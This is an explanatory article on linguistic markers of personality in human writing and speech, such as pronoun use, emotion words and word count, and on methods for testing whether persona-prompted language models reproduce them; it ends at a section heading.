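# Linguistic markers of personality in human language and in text from language models

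## How are personality and word use measured?

A linguistic marker of personality is a countable feature of speech or writing that people who score higher on a personality trait produce slightly more or slightly less often. The word "I" is the best-known example. Researchers first counted these features by hand. In work published in the 1980s, the physician Walter Weintraub tallied everyday words in political speeches and medical interviews, and noticed that the rate of "I", "me" and "my" tracked people's levels of depression. Hardly anyone paid attention to his work, according to Tausczik and Pennebaker's *The Psychological Meaning of Words* (2010).

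Computers have since taken over the counting. More recently, researchers have applied the same counts to text from language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to see whether a model told to be anxious or outgoing writes as anxious or outgoing people do. Whether the writers are people or models, the researcher needs a trait score and a word count for each one, and a measure of how closely the two are related.

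### Trait scores

Most of this research describes personality with the Big Five, five broad traits on which everyone falls somewhere between low and high. A person high in openness orders the dish they have never heard of. Conscientious people pack the night before. Extraverts start conversations with strangers on trains, agreeable people let the other driver have the parking space, and people high in neuroticism lie awake over a curt email. (These are caricatures of the high end; most people sit nearer the middle.)

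Some studies report emotional stability instead of neuroticism. The two are opposite poles of the same trait, so a correlation changes sign when one is substituted for the other. The sign is easy to get wrong. *The Kernel of Truth in Text-Based Personality Assessment* (2022) is a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones, on word use and the Big Five. When its coders compared the figures they had extracted, they had to sort out reversed neuroticism scores, among other things.

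Researchers usually measure people's personality by self-report. The writer or speaker rates statements such as "Talks a lot" or "Notices other people's weak points" from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly), and the researcher combines the answers for each trait. Language models can be given the same questions. In *PersonaLLM*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave them the Big Five Inventory, a 44-item questionnaire that includes both statements.

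The alternative to a self-report is an observer rating, in which someone else judges the person. The observer may be a friend, or a stranger who has read only the person's text. Ratings from text alone show which words influence a reader's judgment, but those words may reveal nothing about the writer. *The Kernel of Truth in Text-Based Personality Assessment* therefore reports two sets of tables. The "cue validity" tables relate word use to self-reports from about 84,000 people, and the "cue utilization" tables relate it to observers' ratings. The two sets do not always agree. Self-reports can also be wrong, since people can flatter or misjudge themselves. Only two of the five observer studies in the meta-analysis reported figures for how closely self-reports and observer ratings matched.

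### Word counts

The standard tool for counting words is Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), which the psychologists James Pennebaker and Martha Francis began developing in the early 1990s. They had hundreds of essays about emotional upheavals and wanted to know what distinguished the ones that helped their writers. Human judges worked slowly and disagreed with one another, and Tausczik and Pennebaker report that the judges also tended to get depressed when they read depressing stories.

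LIWC contains lists of words, which its makers call dictionaries. The program goes through a text one word at a time, looks each word up, and adds one to the tally of every list that contains it. At the end it divides each tally by the total number of words. The procedure is simple enough to do by hand on two sentences:

> I was worried about my exam last week. Maybe I should have asked for help, but perhaps it went fine.

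The text has 20 words, which gives the following scores.

| Measure | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First-person singular | I, my, I | 3 of 20 = 15% |
| Negative emotion | worried | 1 of 20 = 5% |
| Tentative words | maybe, perhaps | 2 of 20 = 10% |
| Words per sentence | 20 words, 2 sentences | 10 |

Psychologists also call the first-person singular rate "I-talk". Researchers use the tentative list as a rough measure of hedging. The lists are nested, so "worried" counts as an anxiety word, a negative emotion word and an emotion word. If a study links a trait to both anxiety words and negative emotion words, the two results may come from the same words.

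Twenty words are far too few for a reliable measurement. LIWC's introduction, *How It Works*, advises some skepticism about any text shorter than 25 to 50 words, and rare categories need much longer texts. *Closed- and Open-Vocabulary Approaches to Text Analysis* (Eichstaedt, Kern and colleagues, 2021) reports that 500 words randomly selected from Facebook posts contained 56 pronouns and 11 negative emotion words. If words occurred independently, chance would typically change the pronoun count by 7 or 8 between such samples, or about 13%, and the negative emotion count by about 3, or 30%. A short text can therefore give a usable rate for pronouns even when its rate for negative emotion words is nearly useless.

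Somebody also has to decide what goes on the lists. Articles are easy ("a", "an" and "the"). For emotion and other subjective categories, three judges voted on each candidate word, two votes settled the matter, and a second panel then repeated the exercise. The judges' agreement in that second round was 93% or higher. But they were agreeing about words in isolation, and a word in a sentence can do something else:

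- "I was not worried" scores exactly as much negative emotion as "I was very worried". LIWC does have a list of negations, but it counts "not" separately and does not connect it to the word that follows.
- "Oh wonderful, another exam" scores as positive emotion. The program has no means of detecting irony.
- "Mad" is on the anger list, so "I'm mad about him" counts as anger.
- Some entries are word stems, which match any ending. Eichstaedt and colleagues give the example of "seem", which also catches "seemly", a word for proper behavior.

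*How It Works* argues that such errors seldom matter much. Someone who is "mad about" a person in the happy sense will probably use other happy words too, and few other angry ones, so the total comes out about right. This argument is good when the errors are scattered and the text is long, but weaker when the errors all shift the score in the same direction. A writer trying to sound calm, such as a language model instructed to be emotionally stable, might produce "nothing frightened me" and "I never panicked", and each phrase would raise the negative emotion score.

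The version of LIWC also matters. *The Kernel of Truth in Text-Based Personality Assessment* found that associations were mostly stronger in studies that used older versions, and in those with longer texts. Jiang and colleagues used a recent version, LIWC-22, on their model text. Comparisons between such results and human figures from the 2000s therefore rely on slightly different measures.

### Correlation and Cohen's d

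A correlation, *r*, measures how close the relationship between two quantities is to a straight line. It ranges from −1 (a perfect line, with one falling as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relationship) to 1 (a perfect line, with both rising together). Its square is the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for. An *r* of .10, roughly the top of the range for single word categories and self-reported traits, therefore accounts for 1% of the variation.

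Some of that weakness comes from the questionnaires. If a trait score is partly noise, the noise drags the correlation toward zero. Researchers estimate what a noise-free questionnaire would have given by dividing by the square root of its reliability:

ρ = *r* / √α

Cronbach's alpha (α) measures how consistently people answer the items for one trait, normally on a scale from 0 to 1. For conscientiousness on the 44-item Big Five Inventory, α averages .81 in the studies in the meta-analysis, so an *r* of .10 becomes .10/√.81, or .11. A ten-item questionnaire used in some of the same studies has an α of only .40 for agreeableness, which would turn the same .10 into .16. In the pooled self-report results, the correction rarely changes a correlation by more than .02.

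The correction for unreliability applies only to the questionnaire, not to the word counts. Questionnaire items about the same trait should correlate, but words in the same category often don't. Tausczik and Pennebaker calculated an α of .14 for the articles "a", "an" and "the", which would be far too low for a questionnaire, even though the three words clearly belong together. Without a suitable estimate of reliability for the word lists, nobody can say exactly how much larger the true associations are.

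Experiments with two groups usually report Cohen's *d* instead: the difference between the groups' averages, divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread) within the groups. The usual conversion between the two statistics is

*d* = 2*r* / √(1 − *r*²)

For *r* = .10, this gives 0.20/0.995, or about 0.2. The formula can be understood by comparing a person one standard deviation above average on the trait with a person one standard deviation below. Their trait scores are two standard deviations apart, so their expected word rates differ by 2*r*, or 0.2 standard deviations of the word rate. Word rates still vary among people with the same trait score, with a standard deviation of √(1 − *r*²) in the same units, and dividing 2*r* by that spread gives *d*.

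A randomly chosen high scorer uses the word more than a randomly chosen low scorer with probability Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. The √2 appears because the difference between two random draws has √2 times the spread of a single draw. For *d* = 0.2, the probability is Φ(0.14), or about 56%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The figure is lower still if "high" only means above average. By a formula that *Probability-of-Superiority SEM (PS-SEM)* attributes to Dunlap, a person who is above average on the trait then has a 53% chance of being above average on the word.

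The conversion from *r* to *d* assumes two groups of equal size (or a continuous trait, as above). *General formulae for transforming Pearson's r to the scale of Cohen's d* (Metsämuuronen, 2026) shows how inaccurate it can be when the groups are unequal. An *r* of .25 corresponds to a *d* of 0.52 when the groups are equal, but to 1.18 when one group holds 95% of the cases. Metsämuuronen also warns against reading "small" as "unimportant", since a correlation of about .03 between aspirin and its medical benefit was enough to prevent thousands of deaths. For word use, an *r* of .10 is almost no help in judging one person from one letter. The correlation can still be real, but a study needs nearly 800 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

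### Persona prompts

A language model has no life history from which a friend could rate it, so researchers mostly assign the trait. They do this with a persona prompt, an instruction to write as a character with stated traits. Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026), in *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, used prompts such as "You are an introverted person: reserved, quiet, and reflective", with a matching prompt for the extravert. (Training a trait into the model is the other route.)

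Prompts differ in how many personality traits they specify. Han and colleagues set a single trait, high or low. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) also sets one trait at a time, always high, and adds a baseline condition in which the prompt mentions no trait. Jiang and colleagues specified all five traits at once, for instance a character who is "introverted, antagonistic, conscientious, emotionally stable, and open to experience". With two poles per trait, this allows 32 different characters.

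One way to check whether a model has taken on an assigned personality is to give it a personality questionnaire. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) tested 18 models and found that some gave reliable and valid scores under particular prompts, with better evidence for larger models and for those trained to follow instructions. Jiang and colleagues found that the answers of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two OpenAI models of that period, matched the assigned traits with large effects. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model told to be introverted and then asked whether it talks a lot can answer correctly by restating the instruction. The instruction has a much less obvious effect on which pronouns the model uses in a story about a holiday.

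### Four tests of carry-over

Carry-over is the degree to which a human association between a marker and a trait also holds in model text. A model can match one part of the human pattern and get another badly wrong, so four tests measure the parts separately.

The easiest test is whether a trait changes word use in the same direction in models as in people. If people higher in a trait use more of some kind of word, text from a model with that trait should contain more of it too. A model that changed its word rates at random would pass half the time, so a single pass is weak evidence unless many others accompany it.

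A test of selectivity checks whether markers unrelated to a trait stay the same when a model is instructed to show that trait. In people, for example, self-reported extraversion has almost no relation to the use of "I", so an instruction to be extraverted should leave the rate of "I" roughly unchanged. Many studies cannot run this test. Han and colleagues examined only the LIWC categories that earlier research had tied to each trait, so they could check only the direction of change. Prompts that set one trait also leave the others unspecified. If the model writes an introvert as a nervous person, markers of neuroticism will appear even though the prompt never mentioned it. A null result is also weak evidence unless the sample is large. With 320 stories, one for each persona in *PersonaLLM*, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it is about .16 or larger, which is larger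 than nearly all the correlations found in people.

A model might also reproduce a human marker but exaggerate its size. For example, people high in neuroticism use more negative emotion words, and a model playing a neurotic character might show the same difference but ten times as large. Comparing sizes is difficult because a persona prompt usually describes an extreme, and most people are not extreme. If the prompts produce characters two standard deviations above and below the average person, a marker with an *r* of .10 in the population would show an *r* of about .20 among the characters, even with no exaggeration by the model. Nobody knows how many standard deviations "highly extroverted" corresponds to, so an effect twice the human size is hard to interpret, but one ten times the human size would indicate exaggeration.

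The last test is how much texts vary among writers with the same trait level. When *r* is .10, 99% of the variation in a word's rate is among people with identical trait scores, so equally neurotic people differ in their use of "I" almost as much as people in general do. A model given the same prompt a hundred times may produce a hundred rather similar texts. It would then fail this test and also distort the test of size, because *d* is the difference between group means divided by the spread within groups. If two groups differ by half a percentage point in their rate of "I", *d* is 0.2 when writers within each group typically vary by 2.5 points, but 1.0 when they vary by only half a point. A *d* from model text therefore means little without the raw percentages and their spread.

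## Which kinds of words go with which Big Five traits in human speech and writing?

One of the first large attempts to match LIWC counts with the Big Five used student essays. James Pennebaker, who co-developed LIWC, and Laura King had psychology students write whatever came to mind for 20 minutes and fill out a personality questionnaire. Their 1999 analysis covered more than 1,200 students. The collection later grew, and Mairesse, Walker and colleagues trained programs to guess personality from 2,479 of the essays, or 1.9 million words, in *Using Linguistic Cues for the Automatic Recognition of Personality* (2007).

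Pennebaker and King first had to show that word use is stable enough to reflect a trait, rather than depending only on the day's events. They examined the daily diaries of 15 patients in addiction treatment, the daily assignments of 35 students and the journal abstracts of 40 social psychologists. More than 36 language measures were reasonably consistent across each writer's texts.

The correlations with personality were small but significant. Mairesse and colleagues give the main ones:

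- Neurotic students used more first-person singular pronouns and more negative emotion words, and fewer positive emotion words.
- Agreeable students used more positive and fewer negative emotion words, and fewer articles.
- Conscientious students avoided negations, negative emotion words and words like "should" and "would", which LIWC calls discrepancies.
- Students high in openness preferred long words and tentative words, and avoided "I" and the present tense.

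The essays themselves make it easier to see how small the differences are. Mairesse and colleagues print an extract from an extremely neurotic student, who complains about a friend barging in, and one from an extremely stable student, who expects to excel at a sport. First-person singular words make up 9 of the 55 words (16%) in the neurotic student's extract and 10 of the 60 (17%) in the stable student's. But the neurotic student writes "annoy" three times, and the stable student uses no comparable word.

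A 20-minute essay is short, though, and the students wrote only because a psychologist had asked them to. Blogs are longer, and people write them unprompted. The psychologist Tal Yarkoni collected 694 blogs, which averaged 115,423 words each and spanned about two years, and he had Big Five scores for 576 of the bloggers. In *Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media*, Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2013) compared their LIWC results with Yarkoni's because they considered his the most thorough of the earlier ones.

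Yarkoni correlated the use of 66 LIWC word categories with the five traits. Of the 330 correlations, 145 were significant at the 5% level; chance alone would produce about 17. He replicated 15 of 30 correlations from Pennebaker and King's study. Neuroticism correlated .16 with negative emotion words and .12 with "I". The strongest correlation was −.23, between agreeableness and anger words.

These correlations are low even though each person contributed a book's worth of text, enough to measure their word use reliably. Yarkoni split each blog's posts at random into two halves, and on average a category's rate in one half correlated .81 with its rate in the other. That implies a reliability of about .90 for the whole blog, so correcting for unreliability would raise a correlation of .16 only to .17.

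Some earlier, much smaller studies had reported much larger correlations. With 94 people, a correlation has to reach about .20 to be significant, so any significant result will look large. Yarkoni simulated 10,000 tests of a true correlation of .10. The significant results averaged .25 with 94 people and .12 with 694.

### The pooled correlations

The best estimates come from *The Kernel of Truth in Text-Based Personality Assessment*, which pools 31 samples (85,724 people) and covers 52 word categories. Together, the categories account for an average of 5.1% of the variance in a self-reported trait, after correction for unreliable questionnaires. They predict openness best (6.7%) and extraversion worst (3.4%). For the average trait, knowing how often a writer uses words from each category could reduce the typical error of a guess by less than 3%.

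The table below gives the corrected correlations for six measures, from 25 samples with self-reports. *The Kernel of Truth in Text-Based Personality Assessment* reports correlations with emotional stability, so the signs in the first column are reversed from the original. Bold marks correlations whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

| Measure | Neuroticism | Extraversion | Openness | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness |
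|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person singular | **.10** | .01 | **−.07** | −.01 | −.03 |
| Negative emotion words | **.12** | **−.03** | .01 | **−.10** | **−.12** |
| Positive emotion words | −.02 | **.07** | −.03 | **.10** | **.05** |
| Tentative words | **.03** | **−.07** | .01 | **−.04** | **−.06** |
| Words over six letters | **−.05** | −.02 | **.11** | −.01 | .02 |
| Total word count | **.05** | **.03** | **.07** | .02 | .00 |

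People high in neuroticism use the first-person singular ("I") slightly more, and people high in openness use it slightly less. The older literature on extraversion was contradictory. Mairesse and colleagues compiled a list of cues from it in which introverts choose self-focused topics but make few self-references. The pooled correlation between extraversion and use of "I" is .01, which supports neither pattern.

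Negative emotion words mark low conscientiousness as well as they mark neuroticism, the trait they are usually associated with, and they mark low agreeableness almost as well. A high count of them is therefore poor evidence about which of the three traits the writer has. Narrower word lists separate the traits better. Anxiety words correlate .09 with neuroticism, −.04 with conscientiousness and .00 with agreeableness, while anger words correlate .06, −.10 and −.14 with the same traits. Swear words follow the same pattern as anger words. If a study reports only the total for negative emotion words, the writers it classes as neurotic may be rude rather than anxious.

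Agreeable people and extraverts use more positive emotion words, as do conscientious people to a lesser degree. Neuroticism is almost unrelated to the use of these words. Calm people write fewer negative emotion words than anxious people, but not noticeably more positive ones. Words about other people are a better marker of extraversion than positive emotion words are. Of the 52 word categories, social words correlate most strongly with extraversion (.08), and words about friends (.07) and "we" (.06) also correlate with it.

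**Tentative words** are more closely linked to introversion (a correlation of −.07 with extraversion) and low conscientiousness than to neuroticism (.03). Among Yarkoni's bloggers, the correlation with neuroticism was .12, about as strong as those with introversion and low conscientiousness. Pennebaker and King found that open people hedge more, but the correlation with openness is now only .01.

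People high in openness use more words over six letters, and the estimate is unusually precise, with a confidence interval from .09 to .12. The other openness results also fit a more formal, less domestic style. Open people use more articles (.09), fewer pronouns (−.08), and fewer words about family and home (−.08 each). A smaller share of their words appears in LIWC's dictionaries (−.09).

**Total word count.** People high in openness or neuroticism write a little more. Extraversion's correlation with word count is .03, which seems low for a trait that people associate with talking. The correlation is quite different in samples of speech.

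All thirteen Pennebaker and King associations in the bulleted list have the same sign in the pooled results, but four are no larger than .03: neuroticism with positive emotion words, agreeableness with articles, conscientiousness with discrepancies, and openness with tentative words. The two sets of results are also not fully independent, because the pooled samples include the student essays.

The total of 84,000 people also calls for caution. About 72,000 of them come from the Facebook dataset that Schwartz and colleagues analyzed, where the average age was 23, so most of the people in the pool are young Facebook users from around 2010. They do not completely determine the averages, however. A single sample of 84,000 people would give a confidence interval of about ±.007 around each correlation, but the actual intervals are mostly about ±.03. This suggests that the correlations vary between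 samples by more than chance and that the pooling method accounts for this variation.

### Sentence length

The meta-analysis has no row for words per sentence, and Yarkoni did not analyze it. Mairesse and colleagues report findings about sentence length only for extraversion. They list "many words per sentence" as a cue for introverts and "few words per sentence" as one for extraverts. Their list combines six earlier reviews and studies, and it gives the direction of the difference but not its size. They also list simple constructions as typical of extraverts, but mark this cue with an asterisk because earlier work had only hypothesized it.

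There is some indirect support in research on formality. The linguist Jean-Marc Dewaele and the systems theorist Francis Heylighen proposed a score that rises with the parts of speech that make a text explicit and falls with those that rely on shared context:

F = (nouns + adjectives + prepositions + articles − pronouns − verbs − adverbs − interjections + 100) / 2

Each term is a percentage of all words. The two sentences about the exam in the previous section have 20 words: 3 nouns, 2 adjectives, 2 prepositions, 4 pronouns, 5 verbs, 3 adverbs and the word "but". They contain no articles or interjections. Their score is (15 + 10 + 10 + 0 − 20 − 25 − 15 − 0 + 100)/2, or 37.5. Scores can range from 0 for a text of only verbs to 100 for a text of only nouns.

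Heylighen and Dewaele found that introverts speak more formally. The pooled LIWC correlations weakly support this, with extraverts using fewer articles (−.04) and prepositions (−.02) and more pronouns (.03). Formal writing often has longer sentences, but these findings are only weak evidence that introverts' sentences are longer, because the formality score does not measure sentence length and the correlations are so small.

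Sentence length is also hard to measure. In a transcript, the typist decides where sentences end, and in a blog or status update, a writer who skips full stops appears to write very long sentences. LIWC would give an extravert's run-on message and an introvert's carefully built sentence the same length score if they had the same number of words. Introverts may write somewhat longer sentences, but no pooled human estimate is precise enough to serve as a benchmark.

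### Speech and writing

Spoken language is much harder to collect than written language. In 2006, Matthias Mehl and colleagues recorded speech by having 96 students wear a recorder for two days. It switched on for short periods during the day, without the students knowing when. Transcribers typed out what the students said, and LIWC counted the words. The transcripts read nothing like essays. For example, Mairesse and colleagues reproduce one from an extreme extravert that begins with a complaint about watery yogurt.

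The difference is clearest in total word count. In *The Kernel of Truth in Text-Based Personality Assessment*, extraversion correlates .03 with word count in the 21 written samples and .23 in the four spoken samples (confidence interval .16 to .30). The spoken correlation was nearly the same (.22) in a second analysis that replaced Mehl's recordings with other texts from the same participants, which left three spoken samples.

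An obvious explanation is that a word count measures different things in the two settings. When everyone writes for 20 minutes, it mostly reflects how fast people write. When a recorder runs all day, it reflects how much of the day they spend talking to someone, and extraverts spend more. In later recordings of 462 adults between 24 and 94 years old, extraversion correlated .28 with the number of words and .20 with the share of time spent talking. (These recordings are not separate confirmation, since they belong to the meta-analysis's pool.)

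Other markers may also differ in conversation. In the same recordings of 462 adults, extraverts used more first-person singular pronouns (a correlation of .14). The pooled correlation is near zero, but it comes mostly from writing, so it may be a poor guide to how extraverts talk. Neuroticism correlated .23 with negative emotion words, about twice the pooled value.

In the meta-analysis, anger words also mark neuroticism more strongly in speech (.13) than in writing (.06), and "we" marks conscientiousness more strongly in speech (.15) than in writing (.03). These differences are less trustworthy than the one for word count. With 52 categories and five traits, there are 260 possible differences between speech and writing, and about 13 would be significant by chance alone. The supplement lists only the ten strongest. The word count difference is first on that list and also makes sense on other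 grounds, but some of the others could easily be flukes.

Mehl's original study illustrates the problem with small samples. According to Schwartz and colleagues' summary, it found that agreeable people used more first-person singular pronouns and extraverts used longer words. Neither result held in the pooled data, where the correlations are −.01 and −.02. The study also found that men who often said "you" were more conscientious, while women who did so were less conscientious. But dividing its 96 students by gender leaves around 50 in each group, and in a group that size a correlation must reach nearly .3 to be significant. The recordings of 462 adults showed little sign that personality relates to behavior and word use differently in men and women.

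### Text length, formality and LIWC version

The pooled texts vary greatly in length. One social media sample averages 43 words per person, and Yarkoni's bloggers average more than 100,000. *The Kernel of Truth in Text-Based Personality Assessment* found stronger associations in longer texts, including the one between tentative (hedging) words and neuroticism. That may be why Yarkoni found a correlation of .12 for this pair, while the pooled estimate is .03.

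Formality matters as well. The coders called language informal if people produced it spontaneously, for instance in everyday conversation or on social media. They called it formal if people had reason to do their best or time to polish the result, as in a job interview or a student assignment. Only two of the self-report studies were clearly formal, so the analysis combines them with texts from the middle of the range. The differences in the supplement are therefore between informal language and everything else:

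| Association | Informal | Less informal |
|---|---|---|
| Anger words and conscientiousness | −.15 | −.05 |
| Social words and agreeableness | .05 | .13 |
| "We" and agreeableness | .03 | .11 |

The first row makes sense because hardly anyone vents in an assignment, so writing in assignments doesn't separate people who are inclined to vent from those who aren't. People are free to vent on Facebook, and the less conscientious ones do. Agreeableness shows the opposite pattern, with stronger associations in less informal texts, so formality does not always weaken the link between language and personality.

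The LIWC version seems to make a difference of similar size. Openness and words about home correlate at −.16 in samples that used LIWC2001, −.07 with LIWC2007 and −.03 with LIWC2015. For conscientiousness and anger words, the correlations in one of the two analyses are −.11, −.16 and −.04. Conscientiousness and positive emotion words correlate at .03, .10 and .02, which is not a steady decline.

We can't attribute all of this to the software, because older LIWC versions were used in older studies, which also recruited different people and collected different kinds of text. The correlation between neuroticism and negative emotion words falls by about .006 per year of publication, or .06 over a decade, which is half of the pooled value. This decline might be due to changes in the dictionaries, the move from essays to social media, or the gradual disappearance of small studies with inflated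 results. The supplement examines these factors one at a time, so it cannot separate their effects.

None of the pooled self-report samples used LIWC-22. Because results vary between versions, a difference of a few hundredths between a new LIWC-22 result and the human figures in the table above could come from the dictionaries alone.

### Languages other than English

The meta-analysis covers only English, and the evidence from other languages is scattered. Mairesse and colleagues cite work by the psychologist Klaus Scherer showing that American extraverts tend to pause less than introverts, while German extraverts pause more. They conclude that markers depend on culture even within the West. The difference suggests that a marker found in one culture needs testing before it is used in another, though pauses are part of delivery and may behave differently from words.

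In research on students learning French as a second language, extraverts produced more back-channels (listener responses such as "mm-hm" and "right"), relied more on shared context, and used a less varied vocabulary in formal situations. This fits the English findings on extraversion and formality. But the students were speaking a foreign language, so any hesitation among the introverts may have come from nervousness about grammar.

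Word categories do not translate exactly either. Spanish and Italian speakers usually drop the subject pronoun because the verb ending shows who is acting, so "I think" can become a single word. A count of "I" in those languages would mostly capture emphasis or contrast, so the pooled correlation of .10 with neuroticism may not hold there.

### What fixed word lists miss

LIWC can count only the words its makers thought to list. Schwartz and colleagues instead took the words to study from the text itself, a method they call open-vocabulary analysis. They used status updates from about 75,000 Facebook users who had also taken a personality test. Each user had written at least 1,000 words, and the average was 4,129.

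First, a program extracted every word, along with phrases of two or three words that occurred together more often than chance would predict, and kept the 24,530 words and phrases that at least 1% of the users had written. A second program sorted words into 2,000 topics based only on which words tended to appear in the same messages. For example, it grouped the days of the week without any information about what they mean. The researchers then tested how closely each word, phrase and topic was related to each trait, adjusting for age and gender. They applied a very strict threshold for significance because they were running so many tests.

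Many of the results closely match stereotypes. Extraverts wrote "party", "love you" and "ladies", while introverts wrote "computer", "Internet" and "reading". People high in openness mentioned art, music and the universe, while those low in openness often used spellings like "2day" and "ur". Other results were harder to predict. Introverts mentioned anime and manga more often, and emotionally stable people wrote about sports, church, the beach and vacations. Schwartz and colleagues suggest that an active life might promote stability, but the data are also consistent with stable people finding it easier to lead an active life.

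A standard LIWC analysis would miss much of this. LIWC has social categories but none for parties. It also counts "sick" without regard to the next word, so it doesn't separate illness from the irritation expressed by "sick of", a phrase that people high in neuroticism were especially likely to write.

A fixed list can also combine words that correlate with a trait in opposite directions. Yarkoni found a puzzling positive correlation of .08 between agreeableness and LIWC's sexual words, a list that includes both "love" and "porn". When he separated the two kinds of words, agreeableness correlated .33 with four words about love and −.40 with four he grouped under sexual behavior. He chose the words after seeing the data, so these figures probably overstate the strength of the correlations. But a weak correlation for a whole category can clearly hide much stronger ones within it.

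To find out how much information the lists lose, Schwartz and colleagues trained statistical models on three quarters of the users and had them predict the traits of the remaining quarter. The table shows the correlation-like score R for each trait:

| What the model used | Neuroticism | Extraversion | Openness | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIWC categories | .21 | .27 | .29 | .25 | .29 |
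| Words, phrases and topics | .31 | .38 | .42 | .31 | .35 |

When the scores are squared and averaged, LIWC accounts for about 7% of the variance and the open vocabulary for about 13%. Adding LIWC to the words, phrases and topics brought no further improvement, so the open vocabulary already covered the information in LIWC's lists.

Part of the advantage may come from detecting age and gender rather than personality. The prediction models, unlike the tests of individual words, did not adjust for either. Words, phrases and topics together identified a user's gender correctly 92% of the time and predicted age with an R of .84, compared with 78% and .65 for LIWC. Women and men differ somewhat in average neuroticism, and people tend to become more conscientious as they get older. A model that could infer age and gender from a user's language would therefore predict both traits better than chance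 without detecting either trait directly.

The open approach also needs a lot of data. When the researchers looked for words that distinguish men from women in random subsets of their users, they found none with 50 people, 7 with 500 and 1,489 with 5,000. Gender affects word use much more strongly than personality does, so a study of traits would need even more people. Schwartz and colleagues accept that a fixed list can be the better choice for a small sample or a specific theory, and that it makes studies easier to compare. Their vocabulary comes from Facebook between 2009 and 2011. "Party" may identify an extravert there, but it would be of little use in job interviews, where researchers could still count "I" and "maybe".

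## Why does frequent use of "I" go with neuroticism?

In the pooled results, frequent use of "I" goes with neuroticism and is almost unrelated to extraversion. This contrasts with a common intuition, which Berry-Blunt, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) describe in *The story of "I" tracking*, that frequent "I" signals arrogance, self-centeredness and grandiose narcissism, the confident and boastful kind.

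The intuition that frequent use of "I" signals narcissism once had some scientific support. *Narcissism and the use of personal pronouns* (1988) studied 24 men and 24 women, who talked for about five minutes on any topic they liked and then filled in a narcissism questionnaire. Those with higher scores tended to use "I" more. But with only 48 people, the observed link had to be large to reach statistical significance.

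Carey, Brucks and colleagues (2015), in *Narcissism and the Use of Personal Pronouns Revisited*, repeated the test with a hundred times as many people. Five labs collected language from 4,811 English and German speakers and used five narcissism measures. Some tasks were private and others public, in case some people boast only in front of an audience. The overall correlation was .01, corrected from the .02 first published. The published confidence interval ends at .04, which would still account for less than 0.2% of the variation. "I", "me" and "my" were each unrelated to narcissism, and so was the total in every kind of task.

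Across 15 samples, *Linguistic Markers of Grandiose Narcissism* (2019) found that grandiose narcissists used more sports words, swear words and "you", and fewer anxiety words and tentative words, though none of the correlations reached .10. Berry-Blunt and colleagues report that people who frequently say "I" are more likely to be young, female and of lower status. *Could this really be the end?* (2015), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, expressed hope that the null result would finish off "the nonsense about narcissism and pronoun counts", but doubt that it would.

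### Depression and negative emotionality

The link with depression, which Weintraub noticed in his hand counts, has held up much better. *A Meta-Analysis of Correlations Between Depression and First Person Singular Pronoun Use* (Edwards and Holtzman, 2017) pooled 21 studies with 3,758 people and found a correlation of .13 (confidence interval .10 to .16). Many of the results were unpublished, and these did not differ from the published ones, so selective publication is unlikely to explain the correlation. The correlation was about the same in men and women.

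Later estimates fall on both sides of .13. *Context is Important in Depressive Language* (2024) cites a 2019 meta-analysis by Tølbøll that found .19 for first-person pronouns and .12 for negative emotion words. It is odd that "I" is as strong a marker as words like "sad" or "hopeless", since it has no emotional content of its own.

Depressed people usually score high on neuroticism too, so a study that measures only depression can't show which of the two goes with "I". The psychologist Allison Tackman and her colleagues tried to separate them in *Depression, negative emotionality, and self-referential language* (2019). Negative emotionality, which is essentially another name for neuroticism, is a tendency to become sad, worried or angry easily. The team pooled data on 4,754 people from six labs in the United States and Germany, and registered its analysis plan in advance. Depression correlated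 at .10 (confidence interval .07 to .13) with the rate of first-person singular pronouns, and the pattern for negative emotionality was similar.

The researchers then controlled for each measure in turn. Controlling for negative emotionality means asking whether, among people who get upset equally easily, the more depressed ones still say "I" more. For a simple correlation, the calculation is

*r*(ID·N) = (*r*(ID) − *r*(IN) × *r*(DN)) / √((1 − *r*(IN)²)(1 − *r*(DN)²))

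where I is the rate of "I", D is depression and N is negative emotionality. The link between "I" and depression shrank substantially. The link between "I" and negative emotionality did not shrink in the same way when the researchers controlled for depression.

Controlling for a related measure can shrink one correlation much more than another of similar size. Suppose, in round numbers, that "I" correlates .10 with depression and .15 with negative emotionality, and that the two measures correlate .60 with each other. Controlling for negative emotionality lowers the correlation between "I" and depression to .01, while controlling for depression lowers the correlation between "I" and negative emotionality only to .11.

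Tackman and colleagues conclude that frequent use of "I" is a marker of general proneness to distress. I think that is the best reading of the data, but some of the difference could come from the depression questionnaires. They usually ask about the past week or two, and a score that changes from week to week is a noisy measure of how depressed someone generally is. A noisier measure's correlation shrinks more in this kind of calculation.

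The link also depended on the pronoun, appearing for "I" and "me" but not for "my". In Blue's article *Frequent 'I-Talk' May Signal Proneness to Emotional Distress* (2018), Tackman and Mehl suggest that "my" connects the speaker to someone or something else ("my sister", "my car") and so takes attention off the self. LIWC's first-person singular category combines all three words, so the usual count probably slightly understates the link.

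The link appeared when people talked about personal matters such as a recent breakup, described their identity or reported their passing thoughts, but it disappeared in impersonal tasks such as describing a picture. Anxious people therefore don't seem to have a general habit of saying "I".

### Vulnerable narcissism and rumination

One kind of narcissism, vulnerable narcissism, does go with frequent use of "I". Vulnerable narcissists are as preoccupied with themselves as grandiose ones, but they are insecure and easily hurt. *Notes from the Underground* (Holtzman, Klibert and colleagues, 2024) examined them in five studies of 211 to 1,253 people each. The second study traced their greater use of "I" to the neuroticism that is part of vulnerable narcissism.

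The last two studies examined rumination, or going over one's own distress repeatedly. *Notes from the Underground* combines the evidence and reports that use of "I" correlates at .15 with neuroticism, .14 with rumination, .12 with vulnerable narcissism and .10 with depression. These correlations are too close together to rank, and the four traits overlap heavily.

Rumination partly accounted for the link between neuroticism and "I", which fits the idea that neurotic people say "I" more because they ruminate more. But rumination questionnaires partly measure neuroticism, so controlling for rumination would weaken the link even if rumination had no effect on how people talk.

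### Attention, rumination and topic

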